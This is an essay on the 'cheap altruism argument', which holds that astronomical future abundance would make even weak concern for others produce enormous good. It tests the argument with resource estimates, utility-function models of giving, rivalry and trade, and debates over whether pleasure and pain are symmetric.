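# The Cheap Altruism Argument: Whether Vast Abundance Would Make the Long-Term Future Good

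## What the argument says and what it assumes

According to the cheap altruism argument, if civilisation comes to command astronomically large resources in the far future, even weak concern for others would produce enormous benefit, so the future is likely to be good. Suppose someone who is not especially generous owns a galaxy of 100 billion stars and gives away 100,000 of them. The gift is a millionth of what they own, the same share as one dollar from a millionaire. If each star can support ten billion people, the gift can support a thousand trillion, more than a hundred thousand times the present population of Earth.

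Whether this reasoning works makes a large difference to which problems people should work on. People who expect the long-term future to be good have a strong reason to work on preventing human extinction. People who don't expect that have more reason to work on averting suffering on an astronomical scale, as Crawford notes in *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024). Abundance would also make other goals easier to achieve, including bad ones. An owner who can support a thousand trillion happy lives with a millionth of a galaxy may be able to create as many wretched ones with similar resources, or cover the same stars with monuments.

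### How much there is to give

The best-known estimates of scale come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom calculated how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. He started with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. That would allow 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster. Bostrom concluded that each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

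Readers who doubt that a computer could house a mind can take a second estimate, which allows only biological humans, ten billion to a star. The supercluster then holds 10²³ people, and each second of delay costs more than ten trillion lives. (Bostrom also mentions a figure of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which rests on the rate at which the supercluster's usable energy degrades, but sets it aside because no known technology could put all that energy to use.)

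Both estimates also assume that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, partly because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster would probably be able to provide at least minimally favourable conditions. But it might not choose to provide them. "Astronomical Waste" estimates what resources could do, while the cheap altruism argument is an attempt to show that someone would choose to use them for others' benefit.

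*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) considers a much larger region than Bostrom's supercluster. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even a signal sent now at the speed of light could never reach most of the galaxies that astronomers can see. About 20 billion galaxies remain within reach, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, at least a hundred million times as many as in Bostrom's supercluster. This sets an upper limit on *accessible resources*, the matter and energy that a spacefaring civilisation could ever reach and use. The true figure may be far lower, because ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, and about 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, which may be unusable. Ord's limits also depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating.

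Even so, very large errors in this estimate would not undermine the cheap altruism argument. If ten billion people shared 20 billion galaxies equally, each would get two. Even if slow ships reduced the total by a factor of a thousand, each person would still get at least a hundred million stars.

### The premises

Call anyone who decides what to do with some share of the accessible resources a controller, whether that is a person, a group or a machine. The argument then runs:

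1. Resources will be vast for each controller, and not only in total.
2. Some controllers will care at least a little about others.
3. Their wants for themselves will leave a surplus, or they will give a fixed share to others.
4. What they fund will be good.
5. Equally cheap harmful motives will not cancel it.

Therefore the future is good in expectation.

"In expectation" refers to *expected value*, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a future worth 100 and a nine-in-ten chance of one worth −5 give an expected value of 5.5, although the likely outcome is bad. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend roughly this kind of judgement. They think the good futures contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue, because in a bad future most resources would go to things that are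 neither good nor bad, but they don't claim that most futures will be good. Crawford doubts that anyone has a principled way to assign the probabilities, and without them the sum has no definite value.

The first premise depends on how many people share the resources, which is easy to overlook when the totals are so large. Ord puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Divided equally among ten billion people, the lower of Bostrom's two population figures, that is 4 × 10¹⁶ watts each, more than 3,000 times the power that all of humanity controls today. Divided among his higher figure of 10²⁵ simulated minds, it is 40 watts each, about enough for a dim light bulb. If every one of those minds is a controller with an equal share, none of them would have a galaxy's worth of resources to give from.

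Premises 2 and 3 concern what controllers want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz distinguish *self-regarding preferences*, which are about what happens to oneself, from *other-regarding preferences*, which are about the world and remain even when one is not affected. Parents who want their children to be happy, even if they themselves would never know, have an other-regarding preference. So do soldiers who hate the enemy and want them to suffer, but soldiers who want the enemy dead only to win the war have a self-regarding one. Other-regarding preferences can be kind, hostile or neutral (a taste for beautiful landscapes, say), and premise 2 requires that some be kind.

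Whether a controller ever spends on others depends on how quickly their other wants are satisfied. A *saturating preference* is one for which extra resources add less and less, and eventually almost nothing. For a *linear preference*, each extra unit adds as much as the last. Suppose a controller's self-regarding preferences saturate while a faint concern for others is linear. Past some level of wealth, every additional star does more to satisfy the concern for others than the self-regarding preferences. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, sets out this reasoning, which implies that a very rich person with even a weak preference for promoting the good would eventually devote almost all their resources to it. That is a much stronger claim than that they would give a millionth. A more modest way to support premise 3 is to assume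 *fixed-share spending*, which means giving the same fraction of one's resources to a purpose whatever its price and however rich one is. For example, someone who gives away 1% of a salary would still give away 1% if they came to own a galaxy.

Bostrom's paper gives a reason to doubt that there would be a surplus. Future technology may offer new things to buy, such as a vastly longer life or an expanded mind, and Bostrom sees no clear point at which more of these must stop being worth having. Today, Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, which suggests that the benefits of wealth level off. But a controller who values each additional unit of wealth as much as the last has no surplus, however wealthy they are.

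Another possibility is that each controller cares, but too little to pay alone. A *moral public good* is something many people want to exist for moral reasons. Everyone who values it benefits no matter who pays for it, so each would prefer that somebody else paid. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) treats solving this problem as potentially very important to how well the future goes.

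Premise 4 may be the most demanding of the five. *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that in a very rich world most resources will go to whichever preferences saturate most slowly, but points out that these may have nothing to do with altruism. People might collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or want ever more shrines to themselves. Sincere moral aims can also be harmful, and the essay on moral public goods lists sadism and nothingness among the goals that many people could conceivably share. A controller can also cause *incidental effects*, which are good or harm to others that arises as a by-product of pursuing something else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of factory farming, whose technology people developed to get meat, without any wish to hurt animals.

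Premise 5 concerns people who do want to hurt others. *Spite* is willingness to give something up to make someone else worse off, and wealth makes that sacrifice smaller, just as it does for kindness. *Hedonium* and *dolorium* are hypothetical materials arranged to produce the most pleasure and the most pain, respectively, per unit of resources. If the same resources can produce about as much pain as pleasure, a spiteful controller can do as much harm with a star as a benevolent one can do good. Premise 5 then depends on spiteful controllers being rarer or controlling fewer stars.

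The later sections test the premises as follows.

| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Vast resources for each controller | Competition and population growth |
| 2. Some concern for others | Indifference and competing aims; whether a powerful AI would spare humanity |
| 3. A surplus or a fixed share | How spending divides as wealth grows; whether people who each care a little can act together |
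| 4. Good results | What a unit of resources can buy; indifference and competing aims |
| 5. No cancellation by harmful motives | Spite, punishment and threats; experiments on the price of giving and harming |

### Three different conclusions

The galaxy owner's gift is enough to ensure that large benefits will exist. The claim that the future will be good on balance is stronger, and the claim that it will be near the best possible is much stronger, but the three are easy to confuse.

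Whether the galaxy is good on balance depends mostly on the stars the owner kept. If each donated star yields one unit of good, the gift yields 100,000 units. If the owner's other projects cause incidental harm of just one hundred-thousandth of a unit per star, the total harm is about a million units, ten times the good from the gift. A *suffering-focused view*, on which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, requires even more good to offset the harm. In some versions, no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering, however large the gift.

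If the other stars hold nothing good or bad, the galaxy is good on balance, but it holds only a millionth of the good it would hold if the owner had used all of it as well as the donated part. A *near-best future* achieves most of the value that could have been achieved, so this galaxy would need more than half a million times as much good to qualify. A gift small enough to be painless is therefore also too small to bring the future close to the best, at least if value grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it.

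Not everyone will accept that proviso. *No easy eutopia*, a companion essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, provides a way to test who does, because it measures the value of a future by gambles. The best future, "eutopia", is more than twice as good as some other future if an even chance of eutopia or near-term extinction is better than the certainty of that other future. So someone who thinks the owner's galaxy achieves a millionth of what is possible should be indifferent between having it for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of eutopia, with extinction the rest of the time. Anyone who would rather have the galaxy for certain values the first thousand trillion happy lives more than the later ones, and for them the second and third conclusions are closer together.

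A future that achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren. A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that a world radically better than today's might also score close to zero on this scale. The gap between "good" and "near-best" would matter less if likely futures were all either extremely good or comparatively worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines three arguments for that view, including that any surviving society will converge on a near-best form, and finds none of them adequate.

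### Two pictures of a good future

A precursor of the cheap altruism argument appears in Paul Christiano's 2013 blog post *Why might the future be good?* Christiano observed that people who are hopeful about the future tend to have one of two stories in mind. In the first, the decision-makers have lives that matter morally and want the best for themselves, and their bargaining with one another produces a world that is good to live in. In the second, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to make the world good. Someone who believes the first story will care today about effective governments, efficient markets and people's understanding of what makes them happy, while someone who believes the second will try to change what people value or to strengthen the altruists.

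Christiano puts more weight on the second story, and would do so even if altruists held only 1% of resources. Self-interested people may look after those who already exist, but they have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to ensure that each new generation is capable of happiness. Bargaining among them could leave a universe full of automation that experiences nothing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also worry that powerful agents might create sentient beings as tools, from farmed animals to digital minds, and that these could outnumber their makers many times over. What happens to these beings would depend on the agents' other-regarding preferences and on incidental effects, and the agents could bargain with each other without considering them.

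Christiano is nonetheless hopeful, partly because he expects patient values to gain influence over time. He predicts that if bargaining succeeds, a mixture of humanity's long-term aims would be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, judged by those values, and probably not a thousand times worse. A future ten times worse than the best would still be very good on balance, though far from ideal.

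In the cheap altruism argument, as in the second story, the good comes from deliberate altruism, but it doesn't require committed altruists. The owner who gives away a millionth of a galaxy is otherwise self-interested, like the bargainers in the first story.

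## How one person's spending divides between self and others as wealth grows

How much the galaxy owner gives depends partly on how much they care about others, but more on how quickly each of their wants is satisfied as they spend more on it. An owner who cares about strangers 99% as much as about themselves may give nothing, while an owner whose concern is a trillion times weaker may give away nearly the whole galaxy.

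Suppose a single controller has wealth W and spends x on themselves and g on others, so that x + g = W. A *utility function* is a formula that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the controller likes better, and the controller picks the split with the highest number. In every case below, the controller spends the next unit of wealth wherever it adds the most utility. Suppose also that W is 10³⁰ units. If that is a galaxy of 100 billion stars, one star is 10¹⁹ units.

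### When wants for oneself run out

Suppose a person's utility is ln x + kg, where x is spending on themselves, g is spending on others, and k is the strength of their concern for others. The natural logarithm, ln, is a standard way to describe wants that saturate. Each doubling of x adds the same amount of utility, so going from one unit to two is worth as much as going from a billion to two billion. The second term is linear, so each extra unit spent on others adds the same amount.

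When the controller consumes x, one more unit for themselves adds about 1/x to their utility, and one more unit for others adds k. So they spend only on themselves until x reaches 1/k, where the two are equal, and give away everything beyond that.

Let k be 10⁻¹². At a consumption of one unit, the controller values the next unit for themselves a trillion times as much as a unit for someone else. With less than a trillion units they give nothing, and their spending is identical to a complete egoist's. With two trillion they give half, and with ten trillion they give 90%. With 10³⁰ units, the resources of a galaxy, they keep a trillion, which is a ten-millionth of one star's resources, and give away the rest.

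Weaker concern for others would hardly change the split. If k were a million times smaller, the controller would keep only a tenth of a star. The controller would give nothing only if k were 10⁻³⁰ or less.

The result is much more sensitive to the assumption about selfish wants. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses the formula f(x) + y, where y stands for altruistic goods and f is any strictly concave function, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The functions ln x, √x and x^0.7 all qualify. A controller with √x in place of ln x keeps 2.5 × 10²³ units, or 25,000 stars, which is still a tiny fraction of their wealth. But a controller with x^0.7 would not start giving until they had about 3 × 10³⁹ units, three billion times what they own. For the controller to give anything away, their selfish wants must saturate within the wealth they actually have, not just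 eventually.

That wealth depends on how many controllers there are. If 10¹⁸ of them shared the 10³⁰ units equally, each would have a trillion and none would give anything, although a single owner would have given nearly all of it. Forethought's essay on moral public goods finds a similar pattern for several kinds of saturating preference. Without coordination, a single ruler funds more of what everyone values than many small owners do, because one person's private wants fill up sooner than everybody's combined. (Whether the small owners could do better by acting together is a question for a later section.)

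### Giving a fixed share

Now suppose utility is (1 − a) ln x + a ln g, with a between 0 and 1. One more unit for the controller adds (1 − a)/x to utility, and one more for others adds a/g. These are equal when g = aW, so the controller gives away the same share, a, at any level of wealth, which is fixed-share spending. If a is 10⁻⁶, the controller gives 10²⁴ units, or 100,000 stars, and someone with ten galaxies gives a million stars.

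If helping one person cost 90% less, the controller would help ten times as many people and still spend a millionth of their wealth. Forethought thinks people typically behave this way now, since they rarely give a much larger share of their money after learning that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had assumed.

One way to arrive at a fixed share is to treat a person as two negotiators, one who cares only about private goods and one only about shared moral goods. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. If that product has the form x^(1−a) × g^a, its logarithm is the formula above.

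Forethought notes, however, that the share for others rises with wealth if the selfish side's gains are logarithmic and the altruistic side's are linear. If the selfish side's gains are ln(1 + x) and the two sides have equal bargaining power, a controller with 100 units gives about 77% and one with 10³⁰ gives about 98.5%. This controller is far more generous when poor than the one with utility ln x + kg, who gives nothing below a trillion units, but is less generous when rich, keeping 1.5 billion stars.

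In these bargains, g is what the person spends, not what society spends in total. This makes fixed-share giving more robust, because someone who cares about their own contribution gives a millionth regardless of what others do. A controller who instead cares about the logarithm of everyone's total spending on others would give nothing if other donors had already given 200,000 stars. At that point, the controller would value the next unit for others less than the next unit for themselves.

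### Wants for oneself that never run out

If utility is x + kg, where x is what the controller spends on themselves and g is what they give, each unit spent adds 1 and each unit given adds k. If k is below 1, they give nothing, however rich they become. Someone with k = 0.99, who cares about others almost as much as about themselves, gives no more than someone with k = 0. But if new technology doubled the good that each unit given could do, k would rise from 0.99 to 1.98 and the controller would give away everything.

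Ordinary selfish wants have diminishing returns. A person has one body and 24 hours in a day, so a tenth house adds less than the first. Copies of oneself would remove this limit. Suppose a controller can run simulations of themselves, each of which costs one unit and lives a blissful life, and regards what happens to each copy as happening to them. The second copy doesn't share its time or attention with the first, so it enjoys its life just as much. On that view, 2,000 copies are worth twice as much as 1,000, and Forethought sees nothing incoherent in wanting them twice as much.

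Many people may not want copies of themselves. Some could regard a copy as a different person, so wishing it well would be concern for someone else. Others could think that running the same blissful life twice is no better than running it once, although the copies could live different lives. Selfishly wanting many copies therefore requires a particular view of personal identity, on which one person can live on in many copies and each counts in full. It's hard to say how common that view would be among people who could make copies.

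But even someone with a mild preference of this kind would spend almost all their wealth on it. Forethought gives an example in which utility is √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g. Here x is spending on basics such as food, shelter and luxuries, y is spending on simulations of oneself, and g is spending on something that everyone values. A ruler with $100 trillion spends $400 on basics, because beyond that another dollar adds less utility than the 0.025 it would add if spent on simulations. The rest goes to simulations, and nothing goes to the shared good. A ruler with $10³⁰ would do the same. If simulations were impossible, that richer ruler would spend $10²² on basics and the rest on the shared good.

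A galaxy full of one person's copies could still be good. If the copies are happy, it may contain as many happy lives as a galaxy full of strangers. The future would then be good because of what the controller wanted for themselves, not because altruism was cheap.

### Concern for others that runs out

Some people want a particular result, such as an end to poverty, and would stop giving once it was achieved. Their utility can be written as ln x + k × min(g, T), where T is the amount that satisfies the controller's concern and min(g, T) is the smaller of g and T. Suppose k is still 10⁻¹² and T is 10¹⁶, enough to give ten billion people a million units each. The controller keeps the first trillion units, gives the next 10¹⁶, and keeps everything else. The gift amounts to a thousandth of one star, and it would stay the same size if the controller acquired nine more galaxies.

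The result may be excellent by such a person's own standard. *No easy eutopia* considers moral views with a low ceiling, on which a flourishing society confined to our solar system could achieve more than half of all possible value. On a linear view, an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of that value. Some views with a ceiling add up goods and bads separately and limit only the goods. Donors with such a view would stop paying for more happiness but would still have a reason to pay to prevent any remaining suffering.

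Concern can also weaken without ever stopping. *Scope insensitivity* is the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of people affected. It is a reason to doubt the formula ln x + kg, in which the controller cares as much about the quadrillionth person helped as about the first.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how insensitive people are to the size of the gift. Suppose concern grows with the square root of the gift, so that utility is ln x + k√g, with k still at 10⁻¹². A controller with a trillion units gives a quarter of one unit. They give away half their wealth only once they have 8 × 10²⁴ units, compared with two trillion when concern was linear. But with 10³⁰ units they give 99.8%, because the square root flattens much more slowly than the logarithm. If concern is also logarithmic, the controller gives a fixed share, and if it has a ceiling, the share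 shrinks towards zero.

Forethought gives two theoretical arguments for linear preferences. One is that the value of helping someone shouldn't depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies or lived in the distant past. Among theories of population ethics that satisfy some standard axioms, only those that make value proportional to population size (at a given level of wellbeing) meet this condition. This is a good reason for a moral philosopher to adopt a linear view, but a much weaker reason to predict that a galaxy's owner will have one, since people's actual concerns can violate the axioms.

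The other argument is that the universe probably contains far more good than any controller can affect. Even if each additional unit of good adds less value as the total grows, one controller changes the total so little that every unit they contribute adds nearly the same value. The controller should therefore value their own contribution almost linearly.

The value of giving can be almost linear when the universe already contains a great deal of good, but this doesn't rescue the cheap altruism argument. Suppose the universe already contains good equivalent to 10⁴⁰ units, and the controller has 10³⁰ units to divide between consumption x and gifts g, with utility ln x + ln(10⁴⁰ + g). Over the range they can affect, the value of giving is almost perfectly linear, but each unit given adds only about 10⁻⁴⁰ to their utility. They would have to consume 10⁴⁰ units before giving anything, so they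 consume all 10³⁰ and give nothing.

MacAskill's own preferences may not be fully linear. He says in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that he is much more likely to end up with strong preferences on a cosmic scale if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge on the same ethics. If there were almost no convergence, he expects his considered preferences would be closer to today's common sense.

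### Wanting more than one's rivals

A controller may also want to have more than someone else. Forethought gives the example of wanting more galactic-scale art installations than a cosmic rival. Suppose two equally rich controllers each have utility ln x + r(s − s′) + kg, where x is ordinary consumption, s is spending on art, s′ is the rival's spending on art, g is the amount given away, and r is greater than k. Each spends on ordinary consumption until the next unit adds less than r, then spends the rest on art. Because they spend the same amount, s − s′ is zero and the art adds nothing to either's utility. Both would be better off if both gave their art money away, but a controller who did so alone would fall behind.

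Economists call something that people buy for display a Veblen good, after Thorstein Veblen. In the models in Eaton and Eswaran's *Well‐being and Affluence in the Presence of a Veblen Good* (2009), such a good eventually absorbs more than all of the extra output from rising productivity, because people give up leisure to produce it. Hopkins and Kornienko's *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (2004) models people who care about their rank in the consumption of one such good. In that model, almost everyone in a richer society spends more on the good, and people at each income level are worse off. If the owners of galaxies behaved like this, they would use most of their extra wealth to compete for status.

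They might not, though. Eaton and Matheson (2013), in *Resource allocation, affluence and deadweight loss when relative consumption matters*, study a good that people value only for having more of it than others do. They show that, under a certain condition on preferences, this good crowds out ordinary consumption and leisure as an economy grows richer, so much depends on people's preferences. For example, suppose the two art lovers care about the ratio of their spending instead of the difference, so that the middle term is r ln(s/s′). The next unit of art then adds r/s, which falls as s rises, and each stops buying art at s = r/k. If r is 1 and k is 10⁻¹², they each buy another trillion units and then give the rest away.

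Rivalry also costs a controller little when no one else is nearly as rich. If a controller with 10³⁰ units of wealth only wants to come first and the next richest person has 10²⁰, spending about a ten-billionth of their wealth is enough to stay ahead. The surplus that could go to others is most at risk when controllers have similar wealth and always want a bigger lead.

### Which preferences the argument needs

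The table gives the results for a controller with 10³⁰ units.

| Preference | Utility | Amount given | Share given as wealth grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating wants for oneself, linear concern for others | ln x + kg, with k = 10⁻¹² | All but 10¹² | Approaches 100% |
| Fixed share | (1 − a) ln x + a ln g, with a = 10⁻⁶ | 10²⁴ | Stays at one millionth |
| Linear wants for oneself, weaker linear concern for others | x + kg, with k below 1 | Nothing | Stays at zero |
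| Concern for others with a ceiling | ln x + k × min(g, T), with k = 10⁻¹² and T = 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | Approaches zero |
| Rivalry that never saturates | ln x + r(s − s′) + kg, with r above k | Nothing | Stays at zero |

Controllers can produce very large benefits by giving others a fixed share of their wealth, or by giving up to a high ceiling. But deliberate altruism can bring about a near-best future only if controllers devote most of their wealth to others, at least if value is linear in resources. Of the preferences in the table, only saturating wants for oneself combined with linear concern for others would lead them to give that much. If controllers are linearly selfish or endlessly rivalrous, even the conclusion that very large benefits will exist doesn't follow, unless other controllers have different preferences.

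Real people may not fit any row. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* says in a footnote that most people today probably don't have preferences about the world precise enough to represent with numbers like these.

### Would linear preferences control most resources?

Forethought nonetheless thinks linear preferences are plausible and would come to determine most spending in a very rich world. It expects people with any linear preference to soon satisfy their other wants and spend the rest of their money on it, and people with only saturating preferences to trade most of their resources to people with linear ones.

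The claim about what people do with their own money is right for anyone who adds up their satisfactions and whose other wants saturate fast enough. It fails for the person who gives a fixed share, and for the person whose consumption is worth x^0.7, it may be true only at a level of wealth that nobody reaches. A linear concern for others also has to be someone's strongest linear preference to dominate their spending. The ruler in the dollar example has a linear preference for the shared good but spends nothing on it, because the ruler's linear preference for simulations is stronger.

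The argument about trade depends on different attitudes to risk. Aliens might already own a distant galaxy, so a claim to it is a gamble. Imagine two controllers who each own 100 nearby stars for certain, plus a claim to a million distant stars that has a 1% chance of being valid. One has linear preferences and values each claim at its average of 10,000 stars. The other has logarithmic preferences and would sell their claim for about ten nearby stars. If they agree on a price of 50, the logarithmic controller ends up with 150 nearby stars, and the linear one with 50 nearby stars and both claims. The linear controller then owns, on average, more than 99% of the stars.

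The average is a little misleading because, if the two claims are independent, there is a 98% chance that both fail, leaving the linear controller with a third as many stars as the logarithmic one. And if the risks were independent across thousands of galaxies, the logarithmic controller could hold a small part of each, get a nearly certain return, and have no reason to trade them away for so little. The argument works best when the risk is shared, for example because aliens are either common everywhere or rare everywhere. Controllers with linear preferences would then hold most of the resources only if aliens were rare, but that is also when the most resources would be available.

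People could have reasons to trade besides risk. Forethought points out that some people may care especially about our own solar system, or want resources sooner, while others don't mind where or when they get them. They would probably trade through contracts for resources in distant galaxies, made before anyone had reached them.

If people with linear preferences do win most of the resources and are altruistic, this strongly supports the cheap altruism argument, since they would want to use nearly all of the galaxies for others. If they are selfish, the galaxies go to people who want copies of themselves, and the trade makes matters worse. A controller who gives a fixed share to others behaves exactly like the logarithmic controller in the example, and sells. The sale reduces their giving from a millionth of 10,100 stars, on average, to a millionth of 150.

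So the argument depends on altruists owning a large share of the wealth held by people with linear preferences. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If 1% of people were altruists, they would make up 10% of the linear group. Its reasoning is that few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But great wealth and long reflection could give many more people linear preferences of other kinds, which would reduce the altruists' share of the group. If wealth were equally divided, a tenth of the resources would still fund a vast amount of good, but the rest would go to selfish or ideological aims.

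Crawford raises a similar problem for Christiano's view that patient people will gain influence over time. Patient people may not be kind, since fanatics can care about the distant future too. In one of Crawford's models, people who share Christiano's values start as 1% of the population and spread 50% faster than people who care only about the near term, while a group of fanatics starts at 0.2% and spreads 80% faster. The first group peaks at just over 20% of the population, then declines as the fanatics overtake it. Crawford chose the rates for illustration and concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently. But the model shows that a process favouring long-term aims can favour the wrong ones, and so can trade that favours linear preferences.

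The outcome could also depend on when people bargain. Forethought observes that if they bargained now, many might get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of, such as comfort and security. Once they were very rich, they would want things whose value to them grows in proportion to the amount, and would be much harder to satisfy. Altruists might therefore acquire distant galaxies for less by bargaining early, before the people they trade with think of filling those galaxies with copies of themselves.

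## How much good or harm a unit of resources can buy

Altruists with a tenth of the resources, or even a hundredth, might still produce most of the good in the world, because nobody else would be trying to. A star devoted to making others happy may support far more happiness than a star devoted to anything else. If the difference is large enough, what everyone else does with their stars hardly affects total happiness, provided they aren't trying to cause harm.

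### Welfare made on purpose and welfare made by accident

Christiano's claim that altruists with 1% of the resources would produce most of the future's value is true only if a unit of resources does more than 99 times as much good, on average, when altruists use it as when others do. He doesn't estimate this ratio, but argues that it should be at least one, because altruists could adopt any other use of resources that did more good by their own standards.

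He expects a much higher ratio, partly because self-interested people wouldn't try to create large new populations. By Bostrom's figures, an altruist who fills a star with simulated minds creates a thousand trillion times as many lives as an owner who settles one with ten billion contented people. Even if a simulated life were worth only a millionth of a human one, the altruist would do a billion times as much good.

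His other reason is that self-interest wouldn't ensure that the new minds were happy. He thinks people could avoid an economy of joyless workers only by coordinating to prevent it, unless some law of nature ensures that productive minds are happy ones, which he finds implausible. (He knows people who think that productive minds are morally valuable whether or not they are happy, and his argument doesn't apply to their values.)

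Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar argument by comparing sentient tools with minds that people create simply to feel good or bad. Tools are designed to perform well, and whatever they feel is a by-product. A tool should therefore produce less pleasure or pain per unit of resources than a mind designed only to feel it. If so, the minds that people create for their feelings would largely determine the value of a future that contains them, even if tools were much more common.

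But the tools could suffer a great deal. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that animals shaped by evolution may suffer more than they enjoy, and that nobody knows what digital tools would feel by default. Magnus Vinding raises a worse possibility in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. If intense suffering motivates well, beings designed for maximum motivation might suffer as much as possible. Someone who only wanted work from them could then cause nearly as much pain per unit of resources as a sadist. Still, the makers of sentient tools would probably prefer them to have good lives if this took few resources, so even slight concern for them could make their lives much better.

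### When a small share decides the sign

Suppose the future contains 100 units of resources. Altruists use one unit to create 1,000 units of welfare. Other people use the remaining 99 for their own projects, and each unit they use causes one unit of suffering as a by-product. The total is 1,000 − 99 = 901, so this future is good on balance even though 99% of its resources do harm.

If the altruists got only 99 units of welfare from their resources, the total would be zero, and with any less it would be negative. In general, if altruists hold a share s of the resources and each of the other units causes an amount of harm h, the altruists' efficiency must be at least h(1 − s)/s. With h = 1, this gives:

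| Altruists' share | Welfare per unit needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| One millionth | 999,999 |

A galaxy owner who gives away a millionth of their resources, and produces 1,000 units of welfare with each unit given, offsets only about a thousandth of the harm.

The result is just as sensitive to the harm as to the efficiency. If only one in a hundred of the other units affects any sentient being, the total harm is about one unit, and altruists with 1% of the resources hardly need to be efficient. If each of the other units causes ten units of suffering, the 1,000 units of welfare exceed the harm by only ten, and much more suffering than that would make the future bad. The same is true if each unit causes only one unit of suffering but suffering matters ten times as much as happiness. On the strictest suffering-focused views, no level of efficiency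 makes the future good if the by-products include the worst suffering.

But using resources efficiently hardly brings the future closer to the best possible one, because whatever altruists achieve with 1% of the resources, they could achieve a hundred times as much with all of them.

A small amount of deliberate harm can make the total negative. Suppose someone uses one of the 99 other units to create suffering as efficiently as the altruists create happiness. The total falls from 901 to −98. About 0.9 of a unit would bring it to zero, or 0.09 if the same resources could create ten times as much suffering as happiness. A later section considers how many people would want to create suffering.

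### The case that pleasure and pain cost the same

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computers that can run copies of animal nervous systems using much less energy than the animals do. If hedonium and dolorium were made of such hardware, hedonium would produce H units of pleasure per joule and dolorium would produce D units of pain per joule. By default, he expects H and D to be equal. This is a guess, because, as *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* points out, no one has built hedonium or even drawn up a blueprint for it.

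In human experience, the worst pains seem to be more intense than the best pleasures. Most people have never had a pleasure so great that they would accept an equally long period of torture to have it again. Shulman attributes this to evolution. A deadly injury could deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while a single sex act gave it at most a chance of one pregnancy, so evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Someone designing a new kind of mind would not have this constraint and could make pleasures far more intense than any that humans feel.

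Evolution may also explain why torture is easier to produce today than bliss. An animal that could trigger intense pleasure at will might neglect to eat or mate, so natural selection has limited pleasure in many ways. For example, delicious food becomes less pleasant on a full stomach, and desire for play gives way to boredom. Animals don't seek ways to hurt themselves, so there was less selection pressure to make pain hard to trigger. Someone with full control over a nervous system could remove the limits on pleasure.

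Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, compares the components of happiness and suffering. Suffering involves a judgement that things are going badly, learning not to repeat whatever led to it, an urge to escape, and thoughts such as "This is awful!" Happiness involves roughly the opposite of each. Hormones and other bodily changes don't have such neat opposites, but they may not account for most of what makes suffering bad. Tomasik concludes that the two look fairly symmetric in principle, though he gives moral priority to preventing suffering.

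One objection to the evolutionary explanation is that an animal that wins a large harem may gain more offspring than an average one loses by dying. Vinding doesn't find this wholly convincing, because having many offspring takes continual effort, while a single death ends all reproduction. He puts more weight on the possibility that evolution's bias will persist. If very intense suffering helped animals compete in the past, it may also help whatever minds compete in the future. That would be a reason to worry about sentient workers, but it's a weaker objection to H = D, since an altruist's hedonium needs only to be happy, not to compete.

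### What counts as a unit

Knutsson (2017) argues that it's hard even to assess whether H equals D, because nobody has said clearly what the units are. He compares it to asking whether a joule could produce more units of fear or of pride. No engineer could answer without first knowing how much fear or pride counts as one unit.

One academic proposal for measuring pleasure and pain is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a subject can detect. This might work for people in a laboratory who report on mild pains. But an engineer could get a high score by building a machine that registers an enormous number of tiny differences, and Knutsson suspects that many of us wouldn't think the machine was suffering especially severely.

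Shulman accepts that measurement involves definitions and value judgements, but he thinks the symmetry holds if we rely on evidence such as the choices that people and animals make and the amount of neural activity involved. Someone who knows a certain pain and a certain pleasure well might be only just willing to endure a minute of the pain for a minute of the pleasure, and we could then say that the two contain equal numbers of units. Knutsson asks how such choices by creatures alive today could support a claim about how much pleasure or pain future hardware will produce per joule.

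If pleasure and pain count as equal whenever they involve the same number of neurons, H = D is close to true by definition, but it no longer shows whether the pleasure is as good as the pain is bad. If something else makes them equal, we need to know what it is before we can count the neurons in each unit. Tomasik illustrates how arbitrary the scale can be with a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 makes up for a reward of 0.3. But someone could just as well treat 1 as neutral, and then the program never feels pleasure and nearly always suffers.

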